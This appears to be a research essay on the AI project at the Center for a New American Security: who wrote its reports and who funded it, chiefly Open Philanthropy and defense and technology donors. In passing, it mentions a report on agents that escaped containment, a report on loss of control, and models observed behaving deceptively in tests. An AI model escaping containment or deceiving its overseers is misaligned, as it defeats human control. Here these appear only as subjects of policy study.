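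James Sanders came from Epoch AI, the research group whose data Scharre had relied on for his 2024 forecast of computing power. Sanders had studied trends in AI capabilities and infrastructure at Epoch, and had also worked as a trader at Susquehanna International Group. The third recruit, Liam Epstein, had just earned a master's degree at Cambridge, where he led a start-up that organized courses on AI safety and biosecurity. He had also interned with the American delegation to the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

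Sanders and Epstein had already worked on the growth of frontier models or on teaching AI safety when CNAS hired them. CNAS had changed the project's name before they came, and a separate August advertisement for a research assistant or associate had already mentioned misaligned agents, so they didn't start the new agenda, though they could influence how CNAS pursued it.

Less than a year later, Sanders had become an adjunct and Epstein was not on the Lab's list. Remler was still listed, along with newer people such as Ben Hayum, an AI policy researcher, and Maria Dooling, the associate fellow for AI Security and Stability.

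### Who wrote the reports

The CNAS project's page lists ten major reports from 2024 and 2025. The table covers eight of them and leaves out the reports on chip smuggling and on computing partnerships abroad. It also includes Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out of the project but is missing from the page.

| Report | Date | Authors | Known to be at CNAS before August 2022 |
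|---|---|---|---|
| *Secure, Governable Chips* | January 2024 | Aarne, Fist, Withers | None |
| *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* | March 2024 | Scharre | Scharre |
| *Catalyzing Crisis* | June 2024 | Drexel, Withers | None |
| *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* | August 2024 | Drexel, Withers | None |
| *Safe and Effective* | March 2025 | Wallin | None |
| *Promethean Rivalry* | Spring 2025 | Drexel | None |
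| *Lessons in Learning* | May 2025 | Wallin | None |
| *Tipping the Scales* | September 2025 | Withers | None |
| *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* | November 2025 | Egan, Michaels, Withers | None |

Scharre is the only one of the eight authors known to have been at CNAS before the project began. He has one of the 15 author credits on the nine reports, while Withers has five, Drexel three and Wallin two. Even if longtime staff wrote both uncounted reports, apparent newcomers would still have written eight of the 11.

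Fist's arrival can be dated to within a few months, but the earliest evidence for Drexel, Wallin and Withers is work from 2023, so one of them might have been at CNAS before the launch. Spencer Michaels was an independent researcher who had once been a CNAS intern, possibly before 2022. Even if one or two of these people were at CNAS earlier, people who came for the project or after it would still have done most of the writing.

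Although the count is good evidence of who did the research, it is poor evidence of who decided to do it. Scharre wrote only one of the nine reports, but he had directed the center's research agenda since 2021, and choosing whom to hire is a way of choosing subjects. Senior staff also read drafts, and Egan and colleagues thanked Scharre, Chilukuri and Kilcrease for comments on *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*.

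Junior researchers at a think tank can still change its direction. The 2025 CNAS advertisement for a fellow listed helping to design new projects among the duties, along with writing reports and supervising younger staff. The best example is the July 2023 comment to the White House, in which Fist, Depp and Withers chose to concentrate on frontier models. It seems most likely that Scharre and other senior people made room for work on catastrophic failures and computing power, and that the new researchers then focused it more sharply on frontier models than the 2022 announcement had.

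### Adjunct fellows from companies and institutes

The Lab's 13 adjuncts in November 2026 included several people from organizations that build, test or study frontier models. Michael Sellitto is head of global affairs at Anthropic. Chris Painter works at METR, which evaluates what advanced AI systems can do. Markus Anderljung works at the Center for the Governance of AI. He and Fist co-wrote the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, with Anderljung as first author.

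Other adjuncts had older links to CNAS. Egan, Fist and Sanders had all worked there, so adjunct posts are partly a way for CNAS to keep in touch with former staff. Lynne Parker and Jack Shanahan had served on the Task Force. Jordan Schneider hosts ChinaTalk, where Scharre had publicized the Safety and Stability project in 2022. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute who studies how new technologies change government, joined in March 2024.

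These ties give CNAS knowledge that it would struggle to get otherwise. Think tanks, like the government, have difficulty finding out what AI companies know. Someone at Anthropic can explain how a company decides whether a model is safe to release, and someone at METR can point out where a proposed test would fail.

The drawback is a possible conflict of interest. CNAS staff have recommended licenses, testing, liability rules and export controls, and any of these could help or hurt Anthropic against its competitors. A company that already tests its models heavily might welcome a rule requiring everyone to do so. CNAS had a similar problem with SparkCognition, its partner in the Task Force, but the conflict matters more when the company builds the models that the reports are about. *Sovereign Agents*, for example, discusses agents from Anthropic that escaped containment.

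CNAS lists Sellitto's employer on the Lab's page but not Painter's or Anderljung's. An adjunct title doesn't show that someone has influenced any report, but knowing who employs an adjunct helps readers judge the risk of influence.

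## Who paid for the work, and what the money explains

Between 2017 and 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended seven grants to CNAS for work on AI and technological risk, totaling about $14.4 million. The last two grants made up almost 94 percent of the total.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Richard Danzig's work on technological risk | $260,000 |
| September 2018 | Renewal of Danzig's project | $400,352 |
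| October 2020 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | $116,744 |
| September 2021 | Working group on military AI, 18 months | $101,187 |
| Probably before July 2022 | Planning of possible AI governance projects | $24,350 |
| July 2022 | AI policy and governance, three years | $5,149,398 |
| June 2025 | AI policy and governance, three years | $8,324,325 |
| **Total** | | **$14,376,356** |

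Open Philanthropy most likely gave CNAS the planning grant before July 2022, because it was for exploring projects on AI governance, the subject of the large grant that month. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's work on AI governance, investigated the planning grant. He also investigated the grant for Scharre's projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*.

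Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* dates the first large grant to July 2022, a month before CNAS launched the Safety and Stability project. Open Philanthropy originally granted $4,816,710 and added $332,688 in April 2024. InfluenceWatch's profile of the think tank, *Center for a New American Security*, lists a 2024 payment of the same amount as the addition from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the extra money probably reached CNAS through that foundation.

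The July 2022 grant was 5.7 times as large as the five smaller grants combined, which total $902,633. CNAS's yearly budget comes to roughly $270,000 to $300,000 per full-time employee, including rent, events and other costs. At that rate, the 2022 grant's annual amount of about $1.7 million would pay for six people. The 2025 grant's annual amount of about $2.8 million would pay for nine or ten, and equals about a fifth of the fiscal 2023 budget.

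Tax filings suggest that the money arrived at about the expected rate. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a profile compiled from such filings, lists $3.5 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024. No other grantmaker on the list gave CNAS as much over all six years from 2019 to 2024.

Founders Pledge gave CNAS $156,770 from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund to improve how the US government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI. The grant led to the November 2025 report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Founders Pledge chose CNAS partly for its access to senior officials, and noted that several former CNAS staff had taken senior national security posts. It had also funded CNAS's proposal for an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, an idea Horowitz and Scharre had raised in 2021.

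### Contractors, technology companies and governments

CNAS publishes its donors' names each year, grouped by the size of their gifts. According to its list, eight donors gave $500,000 or more between October 2023 and September 2024: Open Philanthropy, Amazon, Microsoft, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, a Defense Department agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and three other foundations. Google and Eric Schmidt each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Schmidt had spoken at the 2017 summit and chaired the federal commission on AI.

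Four years earlier, in fiscal year 2020, Microsoft and Google each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Amazon's cloud business gave less than $100,000, according to the copy of the donor list that InfluenceWatch reproduces. Northrop Grumman was already in the top group. Open Philanthropy does not appear among the donors of $25,000 or more, which fits the two-year gap between its second grant for Danzig and its first for Scharre. The foundation's support therefore grew at the same time as support from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all had a commercial interest in how the government regulated AI.

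The Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it considers an overly militarized foreign policy, has tracked the defense money. In the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, its researchers counted gifts to 50 think tanks from the 100 largest defense companies and nine other contractors. CNAS came second for 2019 to 2023, with at least $6.6 million. By March 2026, Quincy's Think Tank Funding Tracker had these minimum totals for CNAS since 2019:

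| Source | Minimum since 2019 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contractors | $8,085,000 |
| US government | $4,935,000 |
| Foreign governments | $3,225,001 |

The true sums are probably higher, because donations usually appear in ranges and Quincy adds up the lower end of each. Its tracker also leaves out foundations, including the largest funder of CNAS's work on AI risk.

Defense contractors gave CNAS at least $1.42 million in 2024, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. Open Philanthropy's first large grant averaged about $1.7 million a year, so one foundation was funding a single subject on roughly the same scale as all the contractors together were funding the think tank. But the contractors had been giving for much longer. A Center for International Policy review of 50 think tanks found that CNAS had received more from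 defense contractors between 2014 and 2019 than any of the others, according to Quincy's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft (2021).

### What critics think the donors bought

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that critics mainly feared a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro saw the fellowships as Silicon Valley's attempt to influence the government quietly from the inside.

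That complaint fits CNAS rather badly. Three months earlier, Fist, Depp and Withers had asked Congress to license the largest training runs and require big data centers to check their customers. Those rules would have burdened Microsoft, Amazon and Google, all CNAS donors, so the proposal was hardly a diversion from regulating them. The three companies might also have gained something, because large companies can afford a license more easily than small rivals can.

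A few days after Lazzaro's article, Matsakis (2023) named CNAS directly in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. A person familiar with the matter had told Matsakis that CNAS was coordinating with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a new group that wanted to reduce risks from frontier models. Neither organization answered requests for comment. In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which it had produced with the institute. Rethink Priorities funded the institute and had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance, so Open Philanthropy was probably supporting both partners.

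Matsakis objected that groups worried about AI displacing humanity share one intellectual tradition, and that lawmakers also need to hear from people outside it. The objection applied only loosely to CNAS in 2023, when its staff were writing mostly about people misusing AI. It applies better to *Sovereign Agents*, the 2026 report on irreversible loss of control.

Critics of defense funding expect it to bias think tanks in favor of weapons purchases. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* argued that think tanks routinely promote weapons their donors would sell, and risk losing those donors if they criticize them. The Intercept (2021) complained that public descriptions of military contracts with think tanks are almost always vague. Neither article was specifically about AI, but a company that sells AI to the Pentagon gains if officials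 come to believe that the armed forces must adopt it quickly.

Their best evidence about CNAS itself concerns a foreign government. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid $250,000 for a private study of an international arrangement that limits missile and drone exports and had hindered the country's efforts to import armed drones. Michèle Flournoy, then chief executive, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was "what you had in mind," according to the Quincy Institute, which cites The Intercept's reporting. The ambassador praised the finished study, saying it was likely to help push the debate in the right direction. CNAS later released a public report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones drives buyers to China.

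The emails that Quincy quotes suggest that CNAS let a customer with an obvious interest approve the research question, though they contain no request to change a finding.

### The answers from CNAS and its funder

CNAS claims "sole editorial direction and control" over its research and publications. It does no lobbying and refuses most anonymous contributions. Quincy gave it four stars out of five for openness about funding, the same score Quincy gave itself.

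Corporate partners can request two private briefings a year with CNAS experts, and CNAS assigns a staff member to look after them. A company can use a briefing to make its case to a researcher, but this gives it no power over a draft.

The policy does not address self-censorship. In interviews that Quincy cites, the scholars Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas asked think tank staff and grant managers about funding for nuclear policy research. One grant manager said recipients know they may get no more money if they are "very disloyal." An author who self-censors for that reason does so without being told to, and no editorial rule would detect it. The interviews concerned nuclear weapons, but an AI researcher whose salary depends on a three-year grant could feel the same pressure.

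In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser explained in 2020 that Open Philanthropy looks for work likely to improve the outcome of "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He added that the foundation would pay for such work whether or not the people doing it shared this concern. He also doubted that the foundation knew which policies to favor. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

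Muehlhauser's account also helps explain why Open Philanthropy filed a small working group on military AI under risks from advanced AI. He wrote that even a narrow AI system could do harm on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if armed forces used it in nuclear command and it caused a large nuclear war. He thought this unlikely, and possibly unrepresentative of the risks the foundation would focus on. Still, it gave the foundation a reason to fund work on military subjects that CNAS already knew.

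Berger and Oehlsen described a more settled strategy in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* in 2025. They wanted to reduce the worst risks, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and they valued think tanks as places for AI safety and security researchers to work. They presented disagreement among grantees as a strength. Open Philanthropy had supported the groups behind two papers with differing conclusions. One found that AI could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack.

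### Whether the interest or the money came first

If the grants changed minds at CNAS, its authors should have taken up a danger only after they were paid to study it. If the grants expanded existing work, its authors should have been interested in the danger before the money arrived and produced more research afterward. These explanations are hard to tell apart when a grant and a new subject arrive together, as they did in 2022 and 2025.

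CNAS was interested in accidents and arms races before Open Philanthropy first funded Scharre's projects. His study of accidents came out in February 2016 and *Killer Apps* in April 2019, 18 months before that funding began. Carnegie Corporation of New York was by then supporting CNAS's work on AI and international stability. In September 2021, Carnegie paid for unofficial talks among nuclear powers to draft confidence-building measures for AI. Open Philanthropy's working group on the same kind of measures began that month and also lasted 18 months, so the foundation was joining work that another donor already supported.

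Open Philanthropy also seems to have chosen people whose views it already liked, as it had with Danzig. Muehlhauser listed Danzig's 2018 report and a 2019 piece by Scharre among writings he thought had probably improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. Quincy's researchers, who studied other donors, caution against inferring causes from their figures, since a donor may seek out institutions that already agree with it.

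Open Philanthropy and CNAS also had contact outside the grants. Scharre and Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy both attended the Oxford workshop on malicious uses of AI in February 2017, six months before the first grant. People at the foundation could therefore have influenced Scharre by talking to him, not only through funding.

The money's role is harder to judge for compute governance. CNAS had written about chips in 2019, but as a source of American advantage over China. It first listed compute governance as an aim in August 2022, one month after the large grant. Part of the thinking was probably older, since Lamberth and Scharre's study of arms control came out that October and must have taken more than a few weeks to write. But Open Philanthropy had paid CNAS to explore possible projects on AI governance, and then funded a program in that field. It is reasonable to think that the two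 organizations shaped this aim together, along with "catastrophic AI failures," which CNAS adopted as an aim in the same announcement.

The program turned to frontier models a year later, with the July 2023 proposal for licenses. Open Philanthropy made no new large grant in between, and it did not increase the existing one until April 2024, so a change in funding cannot explain the timing. New models and the government's requests for advice explain it better.

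Some of that delay was the time needed to hire people. Tim Fist, one of the three people who wrote the July proposal, arrived around early 2023, about half a year into the grant. Without the money, CNAS might still have commented on ChatGPT and the Senate hearing, as many think tanks did, but it would probably have had fewer people able to answer the White House with a detailed scheme for licensing training runs.

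The commentary in The Messenger and the 2024 report on biological risks both departed from the most alarming view of AI, and Open Philanthropy still renewed the project with a larger grant in 2025. This is decent evidence that the foundation did not dictate the project's conclusions. However, both pieces treated AI-enabled mass harm as worth studying, and a donor has the most influence over the choice of subject.

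The strongest case that Open Philanthropy steered CNAS's work comes from 2025. Open Philanthropy made its $8.3 million grant in June. In August, a CNAS job advertisement mentioned misaligned agents, and by January 2026 CNAS's new aims included work on misalignment and loss of control. Berger and Oehlsen named the same worries in 2025. They also shared CNAS's concern with China, writing that democracies must keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries.

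The sequence still has an innocent explanation. *Catalyzing Crisis* had touched on both dangers a year before the renewal. In the meantime, AI agents had become much more capable, and researchers had begun to observe models behaving deceptively in tests. CNAS would normally have described its plans when it applied for the grant, so the new aims may have been its own proposal, the foundation's suggestion or a compromise between them. The public record of the grant gives the purpose only as AI policy and governance, so it does not show which of these happened.

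Defense contractors were already donating to CNAS when the change of subject began, so their money cannot explain it. Their money may help explain why work on military AI continued throughout, and why CNAS's authors usually asked how armed forces should adopt AI and seldom whether they should, but the backgrounds of Scharre, Work and Flournoy would explain that about as well. Some of the work also went against a supplier's short-term interest. Josh Wallin wanted more testing of autonomous systems, which takes contractors time and money. In 2019 CNAS proposed restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China while Applied Materials, which makes that equipment, was giving CNAS $25,000 to $49,999 a year.

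Egeland and Pelopidas argued that generous funders exert influence by affecting "which questions are asked and which expert milieus are enabled to thrive." Open Philanthropy could have changed CNAS this way without changing anyone's mind, because a grant large enough for six salaries lets it hire people to study the funder's subject. Newcomers to CNAS wrote most of the project's major reports in 2024 and 2025, though the people who did most of the writing on frontier models had not come from AI safety organizations.
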